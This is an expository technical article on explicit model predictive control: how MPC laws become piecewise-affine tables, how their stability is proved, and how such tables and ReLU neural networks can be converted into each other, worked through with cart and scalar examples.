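# Lessons from explicit model predictive control for certifying learned controllers

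## What is explicit MPC, and why compare it with a neural network?

Explicit model predictive control (explicit MPC) is a method for controlling machines and industrial processes that have hard limits, such as a motor with a maximum force or a tank with a maximum pressure. Ordinary model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem over a short future period, applies the first action of the solution, and solves again from the system's new state. Chemical plants, power systems, robots and autonomous vehicles use it, as Li and You (2026) note in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*. Explicit MPC solves the same problem in advance for every state the system could be in and stores the solutions in a table. Each row holds a region of states and a short formula for the action to take there.

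A neural network with ReLU activations (a simple on-off rule inside each artificial neuron, explained below) computes the same kind of function, with one formula in each region. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperlyve* that engineers increasingly train such networks as controllers even though their stability is difficult to certify. Control theorists have been building and checking explicit MPC tables since the early 2000s, so it is natural to ask which of their methods also work on networks.

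### A cart with a weak motor

One small example illustrates most of the vocabulary. It comes from *Explicit MPC*, a documentation page for PPOPT, a Python library that computes these tables. The page gives only matrices, but one can read them as describing a cart of unit mass on a straight track.

The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, here the cart's position p and velocity v. The *input* is the quantity the controller chooses, here the motor force u. A *discrete-time linear model* gives the state at the next time step as a weighted sum of the present state and input:

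next p = p + v + ½u

next v = v + u

A *constraint* is a limit that the controller must respect. Here, the force must stay between −1 and 1, and the position and velocity between −4 and 4. The goal is to bring the cart to rest at p = 0.

Even in this simple model, there are states that satisfy every limit but from which no controller can keep the cart on the track. Suppose the cart is at p = 3 and moving outwards at v = 2. Full braking still puts it at 3 + 2 − 0.5 = 4.5 one step later, beyond the end of the track. PPOPT's table therefore leaves part of the permitted box uncovered.

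A controller can avoid such trouble by staying far from the limits. Jones, Borrelli and Morari (2015) observe in their lecture slides *MPC Part I* that classical designs do this by keeping the target at a safe distance from the constraints, but that performance suffers because the best operating points often lie near them. Borrelli (2003) wrote in *Constrained Optimal Control of Linear and Hybrid Systems* that the usual practice at the time was to take tools for linear systems without limits and patch them with heuristic rules. MPC instead includes the limits in the design problem.

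An *affine function* is a linear function plus a constant, so its graph is flat, like a straight line or a tilted plane. Borrelli defines a *polyhedron* as the intersection of finitely many closed half-spaces, which is a region with flat sides, such as the cart's box of permitted states. A *piecewise-affine law* divides the state space into polyhedra and uses one affine formula in each.

### Predict, optimise, apply, repeat

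At each time step, an MPC controller uses the model to predict where different sequences of forces would take the cart over the next few steps (three in PPOPT's example) and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. The cost here is half the sum of the squares of all predicted positions, velocities and forces, so it penalises both distance from the target and effort.

A *quadratic program* minimises a quadratic cost under linear constraints. The cost is shaped like a bowl, the constraints are flat walls cutting into it, and the solution is the lowest point the walls allow. The cart's program has nine unknowns, six equations from the model and eighteen inequalities from the limits. Two related kinds of program come up later. In a *linear program* the cost is also affine, a tilted plane instead of a bowl, so some corner of the permitted region is always among the best points. A *mixed-integer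 program* restricts some variables to whole numbers. Such a variable can act as a switch, with 1 meaning that a constraint is active and 0 that it is not. These programs are difficult because the number of switch settings doubles with every added switch.

Suppose the cart starts at rest at p = 4. The optimal plan is to push hard towards the target (force −1), push gently (−0.41), then brake (+0.43). The controller applies only the first force, which brings the cart to p = 3.5 with v = −1, and then solves the problem again. The new first force is −0.48 instead of the planned −0.41, because the three-step window has moved forward and now includes a step that the old plan left out. Solving again from the measured state also lets the controller correct for pushes and slips that the model did not predict.

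Close to the target, the limits don't affect the optimal first force, which is roughly u = −0.43p − 1.01v. At p = 4 and v = 0, that formula gives −1.70, which is more than the motor can deliver, and the optimal force there is u = −1. These two formulas are rows of the cart's table. Each belongs to a *critical region*, a set of states for which the same constraints are active at the optimum, so one affine formula holds throughout. The next section derives these regions.

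Around 2000, the obstacle to wider use of MPC was that it had to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Bemporad (2019), in the encyclopedia entry *Explicit Model Predictive Control*, writes that the process industries have used MPC for more than 40 years, but that the need to solve a quadratic program online sometimes confined it to slow processes. The solving time can also vary a lot from one step to the next, which makes online solving unsuitable where an answer must arrive within a fixed interval of perhaps microseconds, according to MathWorks' *Explicit MPC*, the documentation of a commercial design tool. A solver is also complicated software to put inside a small device. The survey *Explicit approaches to constrained model predictive control* (2004) gives high sampling rates, high reliability and low software complexity as the main reasons for removing the solver.

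In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad and colleagues (2002) gave an algorithm that computes the MPC law in advance and proved that the law is piecewise-affine and continuous. The device then only has to find the region that contains the current state, look up that region's constants and evaluate one affine formula. MathWorks notes that each of these steps has a tight upper bound on its running time.

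Lecture slides from the Automatic Control Laboratory describe a table that took 196 seconds to compute and fills 71 kilobytes. Evaluating it takes about 10,700 arithmetic operations, against about 4.1 million for the commercial solver CPLEX on the same problem. On an assumed processor, that means roughly 145 nanoseconds instead of 59 microseconds. These times come from operation counts, so a real chip could behave differently, but with a factor of nearly 400 the table would probably still be much faster. However, tables can become very large, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the prediction, the number of inputs and the number of constraints, as Li and You note.

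### What a stability proof needs

A controller that works in a hundred simulations may still fail in the next one. Proofs of stability are meant to cover every starting state in some set. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) lays out the standard concepts.

A target state is *stable* if the system stays as close to it as one likes, provided it starts close enough. Engineers usually also want the system to converge to the target, and stability with convergence is called *asymptotic stability*. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system converges. For the cart, this region cannot include the state p = 3, v = 2 if the limits must hold along the way. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside.

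The usual tool for proving all this is a *Lyapunov function*, a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every trajectory. Dawson and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a generalised energy, since a system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest. V also yields invariant sets. Because V never increases, a system that starts in the region where V is at most some value c stays in that region.

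Finding a Lyapunov function is normally the hard part, and here MPC has an unusual advantage. Under standard design choices the minimum cost that the optimiser computes is itself a Lyapunov function, as Li and You set out. The cart shows the idea. Its minimum cost is about 12.0 at the starting point and about 5.2 one step later. (PPOPT's example leaves out one of the standard choices, a constraint on the final predicted state, so the theorem does not cover it automatically.)

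A decrease in cost at one state, or even at a million, does not prove that the cost decreases at other states. Yarbrough and colleagues stress that when the Lyapunov function is itself a neural network, training can make the conditions hold at every sampled point and still leave violations in between. Ruling out such violations requires a proof that covers whole regions.

### The network as a controller

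A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. The neuron is active when its output is positive and inactive when it is zero. A network has layers of these neurons, each feeding the next, and the last layer adds up the results to give the action.

Two neurons are enough to write down a plausible controller for the cart. Let z = −0.43p − 1.01v be the formula that holds near the target, and let the network output

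u = −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1)

If z lies between −1 and 1, only the first neuron is active and the output is z. Below −1, both neurons are inactive and the output is −1. Above 1, both are active, the two z's cancel, and the output is 1. So the network outputs z, clipped at the motor's limits, using three polyhedra with one affine formula in each. This rule has the same form as the MPC table, although nobody has shown that the two agree at every state. A set of inputs for which the same neurons are active is an *activation region*, the network's counterpart of a critical region. The number of regions rises quickly with more neurons. A network with eight neurons in one hidden layer, which Yarbrough and colleagues use as an illustration, already splits a square into sixteen regions.

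In practice nobody writes the weights by hand. An algorithm adjusts them in training, and there are two common ways to do it.

The first is imitation. As Li and You describe, an engineer samples many states, solves the MPC problem at each, and trains the network on the resulting state-action pairs. This produces an *imitation network*, whose *approximation error* at a state is the difference between its action and the MPC action there. Engineers have tried such networks on power converters, drones and robot arms, partly because a modest network can be smaller than the table it replaces.

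The second is reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher. The algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward (for the cart, perhaps a higher one the closer it is to the target) and changes the weights to collect more reward. According to Dawson and colleagues, many reinforcement learning methods search only for a control policy and produce no proof to accompany it.

An explicit MPC table and the neural network are both piecewise-affine, so any method that needs only flat-sided regions and affine formulas should in principle apply to both. But the MPC table is derived from a model and a cost function. Each of its regions has a reason an engineer can name, such as "the motor is at its limit", and the cost function also serves as a candidate Lyapunov function. The network's regions depend on its trained weights. They need not correspond to anything physical, and there is no cost function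 to build a proof from. A network trained to imitate MPC is an intermediate case, because it can at least be compared with the MPC law.

### A certificate is not certification

The word "certify" has two meanings in this field, and they are easy to confuse. Control researchers use *certificate* for a mathematical proof object, such as a Lyapunov function, that anyone can check against a model of the system. Aviation authorities use it for a document, the licence or approval issued at the end of certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's edition of Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's civil aviation law, defines certification as a form of recognition, based on an appropriate assessment, that a product, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements.

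From here on, "certificate" means the mathematical object and "certification" means acceptance by a safety authority or under a safety standard. A certificate may be evidence for certification but cannot replace it, because a Lyapunov function for the cart covers the two equations above and does not cover a worn wheel, a faulty position sensor or a mistake in the code.

### The three practices

Explicit MPC has three working habits that one might hope to carry over to learned controllers.

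- *Region enumeration* means listing every region of a piecewise-affine function, with its inequalities and its formula. For explicit MPC the table already is the list. For a network somebody has to compute it, and the number of regions may be too large.
- *Stability certificates* are proofs, usually by a Lyapunov function and an invariant set, that the controlled system converges. MPC supplies a candidate function through its cost. A network either has to stay close enough to an MPC law to borrow that function or needs a new one.
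- *Complexity limits* are bounds on a controller's size, memory and worst-case running time that an engineer can fix before building it. With a network the matching question is how many neurons and layers are enough to keep the guarantees. Li and You call this a fundamental open problem, and offer what they describe as the first explicit bounds for networks that approximate MPC.

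## How is an MPC law turned into a table, and why is it stable?

Alberto Bemporad, Manfred Morari, Vivek Dua and Efstratios Pistikopoulos published the method for building the table in *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (2000), two years before their journal paper. The idea is that a program with finitely many constraints has only finitely many combinations of active constraints, and fixing one combination turns the optimisation into a set of linear equations.

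### The state as a parameter

Let x be the current state and let z be the whole plan, meaning all the inputs the controller intends to apply over the next N steps. The number N is the *horizon*. Under a linear model, every predicted state is a linear function of x and z, so one can substitute the predicted states out of the problem. For the cart this leaves three unknowns (the three forces) instead of nine. With a quadratic cost and linear limits, what remains always has the form

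minimise ½zᵀHz + (Fx)ᵀz subject to Gz ≤ Ex + e

The designer computes the matrices H, F, G and E and the vector e once, from the model, the cost weights and the limits. The optimization omits the cost term that depends only on x, because the choice of plan cannot change it.

This is a *parametric quadratic program*, a quadratic program whose data depend on a parameter, here the state x. Its solution is a function that gives the best plan for each x. The derivation below assumes that the cost curves upwards in every direction of z, which a positive weight on every input guarantees. Each state with an admissible plan then has exactly one best plan.

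### From active constraints to a critical region

For a program of this kind there is an exact test of whether a plan is optimal, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. They attach a number λᵢ, called a multiplier, to each constraint. In the picture of a bowl cut by walls, λᵢ measures how hard wall i pushes back on a ball that is trying to roll downhill. A plan z is optimal for the state x exactly when some λ satisfies

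Hz + Fx + Gᵀλ = 0

Gz ≤ Ex + e

λ ≥ 0

λᵢ = 0 for every constraint i that is not active

The first line requires the gradient of the cost to balance the constraint gradients, weighted by their multipliers. The third requires the multipliers to be nonnegative. The fourth is harder to handle because it requires each constraint either to hold with equality or to have a zero multiplier.

So guess the answer. Let A be the set of constraints that one supposes to be active, and let G_A, E_A and e_A be the matching rows. The constraints in A now hold as equations, G_A z = E_A x + e_A, and all other multipliers are zero. Solving the first condition for z gives

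z = −H⁻¹(Fx + G_Aᵀλ_A)

and putting this into the equations for the active constraints gives

λ_A = −(G_A H⁻¹ G_Aᵀ)⁻¹ [(E_A + G_A H⁻¹ F)x + e_A]

The rows of G_A must be linearly independent for the inverse in the second formula to exist. Everything on that formula's right-hand side except x is constant, so λ_A is an affine function of x, and therefore z is too. The controller applies the first input in z.

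The guess is correct only for states x at which the two unused conditions also hold: no multiplier in A is negative, and the plan respects the constraints outside A. Substituting the two formulas turns both conditions into linear inequalities in x. These inequalities define a polyhedron, the critical region of A. One row of the table consists of these inequalities and the region's formula for the first input.

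Where two regions meet, both formulas satisfy the optimality conditions. There is only one best plan, so the formulas must agree there, and the law has no jumps. The minimum cost is also continuous, and within each region it is a quadratic function of the state.

### A table worked out by hand

Take a system with a single number x as its state:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with u between −1 and 1

Without control, the state x grows by 20% per step. With a one-step horizon, the control input u minimises 2(x⁺)² + u², where x⁺ is the state one step later. Substituting for x⁺ turns this objective into 3u² + 4.8xu plus a term in x alone.

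If no constraint is active, setting the derivative 6u + 4.8x to zero gives u = −0.8x, which respects the limits as long as x lies between −1.25 and 1.25. If the lower limit is active, u = −1 and the balance condition gives its multiplier as 4.8x − 6, which is non-negative exactly when x is at least 1.25. Similarly, the upper limit gives u = 1 when x is at most −1.25. Both limits cannot be active together because u cannot equal both 1 and −1, so three of the four possible combinations produce a region.

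| Critical region | Active constraint | Action u | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1.25 | upper limit | 1 | 1.2x + 1 |
| −1.25 ≤ x ≤ 1.25 | none | −0.8x | 0.4x |
| x ≥ 1.25 | lower limit | −1 | 1.2x − 1 |

In the middle region the state shrinks to 40% of its size at every step, so it converges. To the right of this region, the next state 1.2x − 1 is smaller than x exactly when x is below 5. The distance to 5 grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, since 5 − x⁺ = 1.2(5 − x). A state just under 5 therefore moves away from 5 slowly at first and then faster. From x = 4 the system passes through 3.8, 3.56 and 3.27 and reaches the middle region after eight steps; from x = 4.9 it takes twenty. A state at 5 stays there, and any larger state grows without bound. By symmetry, the region of attraction is |x| < 5.

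No other controller can do better, because if x is 5 or more, the strongest push towards zero that the input limit allows still leaves the next state at 1.2x − 1, which is at least x. This holds for a longer horizon, a different cost or a neural network of any size, because it depends only on the system and its input limit.

### Exploring the rest of the state space

With one input and one step, a person can try every combination. A computer can do the same for any such problem, using a linear program to test whether the region of each set A is empty. But a problem with two states, two inputs, a horizon of five and simple upper and lower bounds has 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, according to the Automatic Control Laboratory's slides. Most of these usually correspond to no state.

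The 2002 algorithm of Bemporad and colleagues avoids most of them by starting from a state. It solves the ordinary quadratic program there, notes which constraints are active and computes the critical region around that state. It then divides up everything outside the region by reversing the region's inequalities one by one. The first piece contains the states that break the first inequality, the second contains those that satisfy the first but break the second, and so on. Each piece is a polyhedron, and the algorithm repeats the procedure inside it. These cuts needn't follow the boundaries of other critical regions, so a cut can split one of those regions, and the algorithm then finds it several times.

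Later methods move from each region to its neighbours instead. On each flat side of a region, one of the region's inequalities holds with equality, and that inequality usually identifies the neighbour. If a multiplier has fallen to zero, its constraint is about to become inactive, so the methods remove that constraint from A. If a constraint outside A has reached its limit, they add it. In the scalar example, as x increases from the middle region, u = −0.8x reaches −1 at x = 1.25, and the lower limit joins the active set.

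Sometimes one constraint replaces another in a single step. The Automatic Control Laboratory gives the example of minimising ½z² + 2xz subject to z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x − 1. The solution is −2x for negative x, 0 for x between 0 and 1, and x − 1 for larger x. At x = 1, the first constraint leaves the active set and the second enters it. Finding such swaps requires solving additional linear programs.

The walk finds every region because, for a convex quadratic program, the regions do not overlap and a chain of neighbours connects any two of them. The slides bound the total effort by the number of regions times the square of the number of variables. They attribute 99% of the computing time to determining which inequalities of each region form a side and which are redundant, which takes one linear program per inequality. Bemporad's *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations*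 bases such computations on nonnegative least squares, a fitting problem in which no unknown may be negative.

In a degenerate problem, the constraints happen to line up so that several active sets can describe the same state, and the rules for finding neighbouring regions break down. The usual remedy is to treat the constraints as if they were shifted by a tiny amount, which removes the coincidence. This restores the guarantees but complicates the algorithm.

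Counting the possible combinations of active constraints gives an upper bound on the number of regions before any are computed. For a single input with lower and upper limits and a horizon of two, each of the two planned inputs can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so the table has at most nine regions. Adding a state constraint raises this bound because it can in principle combine with many of the existing active sets, but it often matters only in part of the state space. The later section on complexity covers how fast the count grows in larger problems.

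### Finding the current region

While the system runs, the device must find which region contains the measured state, a task computational geometers call the *point location problem*. *Efficient evaluation of piecewise control laws* notes that the speed of this step determines the shortest sampling time the controller can achieve.

The obvious method is sequential search, which checks the inequalities of region 1, then those of region 2, and so on. In the worst case, the device checks every inequality in the table. Starting from the previous region and checking its neighbours first would usually save time, but it doesn't improve the worst case much because a disturbance or a new target can move the state a long way between two samples.

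Tøndel, Johansen and Bemporad (2002), in *Evaluation of Piecewise Affine Control via Binary Search Tree*, replaced the list with a tree of yes-or-no questions, each about which side of one boundary plane the state lies on. For the scalar example, two questions are enough: is x above 1.25, and if not, is it below −1.25?

To build a tree for a large table, their algorithm first determines which side of each boundary plane every region lies on. For the top of the tree, it then picks a plane that leaves as few control formulas as possible on whichever side has more. It splits each side in the same way until only one formula is left. Stopping at one formula instead of one region saves a lot of work, because many critical regions differ only in the later part of the plan and prescribe the same first action.

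If every question halved the number of regions, a table with 213 regions would need eight questions. In practice, some planes cut through regions, which must then appear on both sides, so the tree is deeper. Tøndel and colleagues obtained a tree twelve levels deep for an example with 213 regions. With n states, each question takes n multiplications, n additions and one comparison. Twelve questions with four states therefore take 108 operations, and evaluating the formula at the end takes 8 more.

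| | Sequential search | Search tree |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case operations, 213 regions | 20,668 | 116 |
| Stored real numbers, 213 regions | 9,740 | 1,615 |
| Stored pointers, 213 regions | none | 2,945 |
| Worst-case operations, traction control | 68,834 | 156 |

The last row comes from a five-state controller that prevents a car's wheels from spinning. Building the trees on a desktop computer of the time took less than one minute for one and less than four minutes for the other. The sequential method in this comparison was basic, and the authors say it could be improved, so part of the gap comes from a weak baseline. But an earlier specialised method needed 3,489 operations on the first example.

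For a safety argument, the worst case matters more than the average. The depth of the tree is fixed and known before the device is switched on, and it limits how long the lookup can take for any state. The drawback is that the tree must be built in advance. The Automatic Control Laboratory considers such trees reasonable below about 1,000 regions. *Flexible Piecewise Function Evaluation Methods With Application to Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Bayat, Johansen and Jalali, 2011) modifies the method for problems in which the preparation time or memory becomes prohibitive.

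### Optimal does not mean stable

Even if every action in the table is optimal for the chosen cost, the system may not converge. If the weight on the next state in the scalar example is reduced from 2 to 0.1, the best action close to the target becomes roughly u = −0.11x. The next state is then 1.09x, so the state grows by 9% per step. This happens because the controller looks only one step ahead and the cost gives little weight to the next state.

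The standard repair adds two ingredients at the end of the prediction. Write ℓ(x, u) for the *stage cost*, the penalty for one step spent at state x with input u. The total cost is the sum of the N stage costs plus a *terminal cost* V_f, which depends on the last predicted state. That last state must also lie in a *terminal set* X_f around the target. The designer has to find some simple local control law that does three things at every state in X_f:

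1. It respects all the limits.
2. It keeps the next state inside X_f.
3. It lowers V_f by at least the stage cost of that step.

X_f is invariant under the local law, and V_f is a Lyapunov function on that set. The MPC controller never has to switch to the local law, because the proof requires only that such a law exists.

A common choice for the local law is the linear-quadratic regulator, the linear law that minimises the sum of all future stage costs when there are no limits. V_f is then that sum, which has a simple quadratic formula, and X_f is the largest set of states from which the linear law never breaks a limit. For a system with two states and a horizon of ten, the script behind *Figure 7.6* from the University of California, Santa Barbara, computes the regulator, then the terminal set, and passes both to the program that lists the regions. If a system is stable on its own and has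 limits only on its inputs, zero input can serve as the local law, and the designer can leave out the terminal set.

The scalar example fits the scheme if we add 1.04x² to the stage cost, making it 1.04x² + u². With a one-step horizon, the added term depends only on the current state, so it does not affect the action. The terminal cost is 2x², the local law is u = −0.8x, and the terminal set contains the states between −1.25 and 1.25. The next state is then 0.4x, so the terminal cost falls from 2x² to 0.32x². This drop of 1.68x² exactly equals the stage cost, 1.04x² + 0.64x². With a terminal weight of 0.1, as in the unstable version, no linear local law could make the terminal cost fall by at least the stage cost.

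### The stability proof

The stability argument compares the best plan at one time step with a plan for the next step that requires no optimisation. The argument was already standard when explicit MPC appeared, and *Constrained model predictive control* (Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) surveys the work on stability and optimality to which it belongs.

Suppose the best plan at state x is u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}, and that it leads through the states x₁, x₂, …, x_N, the last of which lies in the terminal set. The controller applies u₀ and the system moves to x₁, as predicted. Dropping u₀, keeping the other inputs, and adding one step of the local law at the end gives a plan for x₁, called the *shifted input sequence*.

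The shifted sequence is admissible. Its first N − 1 inputs were part of an admissible plan and lead through the same states as before. The added input respects the limits and keeps the state in the terminal set, because the local law does both everywhere in that set. So if the program has a solution at x, it also has one at x₁, and by repetition at every later state. This property, called *recursive feasibility*, means that the set of states for which the program has a solution is invariant.

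Next compare the costs. Relative to the old plan, the shifted one no longer pays the first stage cost ℓ(x, u₀). It pays one new stage cost at the end, and its terminal cost refers to a state one step further on. By the third condition on the local law, the terminal cost falls by at least as much as the new stage cost adds. The shifted sequence therefore costs at most V(x) − ℓ(x, u₀), where V is the minimum cost. The optimiser may find something cheaper at x₁ but never has to accept anything dearer, so

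V(x₁) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u₀)

The minimum cost thus decreases at every step until the system reaches the target. Adding up this inequality over all steps shows that the total stage cost is at most V at the starting state. If the stage cost grows with the distance from the target, its total can be finite only if the distance goes to zero, which proves convergence. Stability also requires that a system starting close to the target stays close. This follows because V is no larger than V_f inside the terminal set, and V_f is small near the target. V is therefore a Lyapunov function.

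A numerical example with a horizon of two illustrates the decrease in cost. From x = 2, the best plan for the scalar system is −1 followed by −1, which leads to 1.4 and then 0.68, at a total cost of 9.12. The controller applies the first −1. The shifted sequence from 1.4 is −1 followed by −0.8 × 0.68, or about −0.54, and its cost is 3.96. This is 5.16 less than the cost of the original plan, and the decrease equals the stage cost at the start, 1.04 × 4 + 1.

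The proof doesn't depend on how the device obtains the optimal action, so a table that returns the same action as the solver at every state is also stable. According to the 2000 paper, the explicit controller inherits all the stability and performance properties of MPC. An engineer doesn't need to inspect each region to establish this.

### How much the proof covers

The proof covers the states for which the program has a solution, and requiring the system to end in the terminal set leaves fewer of them. With a one-step horizon, the scalar system has to reach the terminal set, between −1.25 and 1.25, in a single step, which is possible only from states within 1.875 of the target. Each further step of prediction widens this range of starting states, because the system has more time to reach the terminal set.

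| Horizon N | Largest distance from the target that the proof covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 2.396 |
| 5 | 3.493 |
| 10 | 4.394 |
| 20 | 4.902 |

For horizon N, the range is 5 − 3.75/1.2ᴺ, which approaches the true limit of 5 but never reaches it. In this example, extending the horizon does not change the action at any state that a shorter horizon already covers. It adds critical regions, for a total of 2N + 1, but the table still contains only three different formulas.

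The original one-step table, without a terminal set, converges from every state with |x| below 5. The proof covers less than half of that range. In one dimension, it is easy to cover the whole range by hand, because |x| shrinks at every step from any nonzero state in it and is therefore a Lyapunov function. With several state variables, there is rarely such an obvious candidate, and the shifted-sequence argument is useful because it supplies one automatically. However, a controller that doesn't meet the argument's conditions may still be stable.

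### What the proof assumes

The shifted sequence works only if the system arrives exactly at the predicted state x₁, which requires an exact linear model and no outside disturbance. Suppose the scalar system actually grows by 25% per step instead of 20%. The table still works well near the target, where the next state is now 0.45x, but the region of attraction shrinks to |x| below 4. From x = 4.5, which the proof covers for a horizon of twenty, the system moves to 4.625 and continues away from the target. A constant outside push of 0.1 to the right moves the right-hand limit from 5 to 4.5. In a system with limits on its state, a disturbance can also carry it to a point outside every region, where the table has no entry. The designer has to decide separately what the controller should do there.

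The proof also assumes that the controller receives the exact state. If a sensor on the scalar system always reads 0.1 too high, the system settles at about −0.13 instead of 0. Many real systems measure only some of their state variables and estimate the rest, which adds an error that changes over time.

Finally, the proof assumes that the numbers in the table are exact, but a binary computer has to round many of them, including 0.8. Rounding the region boundaries can make neighbouring regions overlap slightly or leave a thin gap between them. If the state falls in a gap, a sequential search finds no region and may wrongly report that the problem has no solution. A search tree always ends at some formula, and because the law is continuous, the formula from the neighbouring region gives almost the same action. But the tree also returns an action for states far outside the table, so the device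 needs a separate check that the state lies in the set the proof covers.

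## Can a ReLU network and an explicit MPC table be converted into each other?

The three-row table for the scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + u has an exact equivalent with two ReLU neurons:

u = −1 + ReLU(1 − 0.8x) − ReLU(−0.8x − 1)

The first neuron is active below x = 1.25 and the second below x = −1.25, which gives three activation regions.

| Activation region | First neuron | Second neuron | Action u | Active constraint in the MPC table |
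|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1.25 | active | active | 1 | upper limit |
| −1.25 ≤ x ≤ 1.25 | active | inactive | −0.8x | none |
| x ≥ 1.25 | inactive | inactive | −1 | lower limit |

These are exactly the critical regions of the MPC law. Two neurons have four on-off patterns, but the pattern with only the second neuron active would require x to be both above 1.25 and below −1.25.

Each neuron also corresponds to a multiplier. Where the upper limit is active, its multiplier is −4.8x − 6, which is six times the second neuron's weighted sum. The lower limit's multiplier, 4.8x − 6, is minus six times the first neuron's weighted sum, so it becomes positive exactly where that neuron switches off. The correspondence is this simple because the weights come from the table and not from training.

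### Reading one region off a network

A ReLU network with two hidden layers computes h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) from the state x, then h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), and outputs u = W₃h₂ + b₃. Without the ReLUs, multiplying out the matrices would give a single affine formula for u in x.

Fixing the activation pattern makes this possible. Let D₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron of the first layer and a 0 for every inactive one, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. For any state with this pattern, applying ReLU is the same as multiplying by D₁ or D₂. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020), in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*, use this to multiply out the layers:

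u = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

The matrix multiplying x is the region's gain, and the remaining terms are its offset. For the middle region of the scalar example, D₁ has diagonal entries 1 and 0, so the gain is −0.8 and the offset is 1 − 1 = 0.

The region consists of the states for which the assumed pattern is correct. Each neuron contributes one inequality, which requires its weighted sum to be at least zero if the pattern marks it as active and at most zero otherwise. In the first layer, these sums are affine in x. In the second, they are W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which is affine in x once D₁ is fixed. The boundary of a second-layer neuron bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary, because D₁ changes there. Finding the region this way is the same procedure as guessing a set of active constraints in MPC and then working out where the guess holds.

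Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, work through a case with two inputs between 0 and 1. The hidden neurons compute ReLU(4x₁/3 − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + ½), and the output is their sum plus ½, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1/8 and x₂ = 1/2, only the second neuron is active and the output is 5/8. The formula for this pattern is x₁ − x₂ + 1, and its region is

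4x₁/3 − x₂ ≤ 0

x₁ − x₂ + ½ ≥ 0

0 ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≤ 1

The last line is redundant because both of its inequalities follow from the first two and x₁ ≥ 0. As with an MPC table, an algorithm has to find and remove such inequalities.

So computing one row of the table takes little more work than evaluating the network once. But the whole table can be exponentially larger than the network, as Preto and Finger note. The next section covers algorithms that list every region.

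Even a complete list of activation regions may not match the MPC table row by row. Suppose we add two copies of the neuron ReLU(x − 0.5) to the scalar network, one with output weight 1 and the other with −1. They cancel, so the action stays the same, but the middle region now splits into two activation regions with the same formula. An exact conversion preserves the function but not necessarily the table, because many tables can represent the same function.

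### Building a network from a table

*Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) proved that a ReLU network of known size can represent any explicit MPC law exactly, provided the law's states and actions can be suitably rescaled. The proof treats each component of the control input separately and has three steps.

The first step splits the law into a difference of two convex functions, u = γ − η. A convex piecewise-affine function bends only upwards, like |x|. The scalar law bends upwards at 1.25, where its slope rises from −0.8 to 0, and downwards at −1.25. Putting the upward bend into γ and the downward bend into η gives

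γ(x) = max(−0.8x, −1)

η(x) = max(−0.8x − 1, 0)

The second step is to write each convex function as the maximum of its affine pieces. This works because any affine piece of a convex function, extended beyond its own region, never rises above the function's graph.

The third step builds the maximum in ReLU layers, using the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Let m be the largest value so far and ℓ(x) the next affine function. One neuron computes ReLU(m − ℓ(x)), and the weights of the following layer add ℓ(x) back. Later comparisons still need the state, so each layer also has one neuron per state variable to copy it. A ReLU copies only non-negative numbers correctly, so the states must first be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The lemma behind this step comes from *Universal Function Approximation by Deep Neural Nets with Bounded Width* (Hanin, 2017).

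With n states, each layer therefore has n + 1 neurons, and the network has one layer for each affine piece. Each control input needs two such networks, one for γ and one for η. If γ and η have r_γ and r_η pieces, each control input needs (n + 1)(r_γ + r_η) neurons in total. Hanin also describes a single network of width n + 3 that computes one maximum, stores it in an extra neuron while computing the other, and subtracts at the end.

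For the scalar law, the theorem gives two networks of width two and depth two, with eight neurons in all. Two neurons are enough, so this size is sufficient but not the smallest possible.

The depth depends on how many pieces the convex functions γ and η have. In Karg and Lucia's example, an oscillator with two states, each has three pieces, fewer than the five critical regions. In larger problems, γ and η can have more pieces than there are critical regions. A simple general method for finding them extends every region boundary across the whole state space, and ten lines can cut a plane into as many as 56 pieces.

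The theorem guarantees that exact weights exist, but Karg and Lucia only approximated them for their oscillator. They trained the two networks on 1,000 random states until the largest error was below 0.001, and counted that as exact.

### Fewer neurons and fewer layers

Later work reduced these sizes. Chen, Garudadri and Rao (2022), in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*, proved that the number of neurons need grow no faster than the square of the number of pieces, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a network. For functions of two inputs, Zanotti (2025), in *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²*, reduced this to linear growth with only two hidden layers. The construction adds up 9p terms for a function with p pieces, each comparing three affine functions. The pieces need not be convex,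 which suits control laws because neighbouring critical regions with the same first action can count as one piece.

How many layers a network needs was an open question until recently. With one state, a single hidden layer is enough, as in the scalar example. It is not enough in general, since no network with one hidden layer can compute the maximum of three independent numbers. For n inputs, log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, were known to be enough, and a conjecture held that this was the best possible. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers are always enough, and a computer has checked one of its two proofs.

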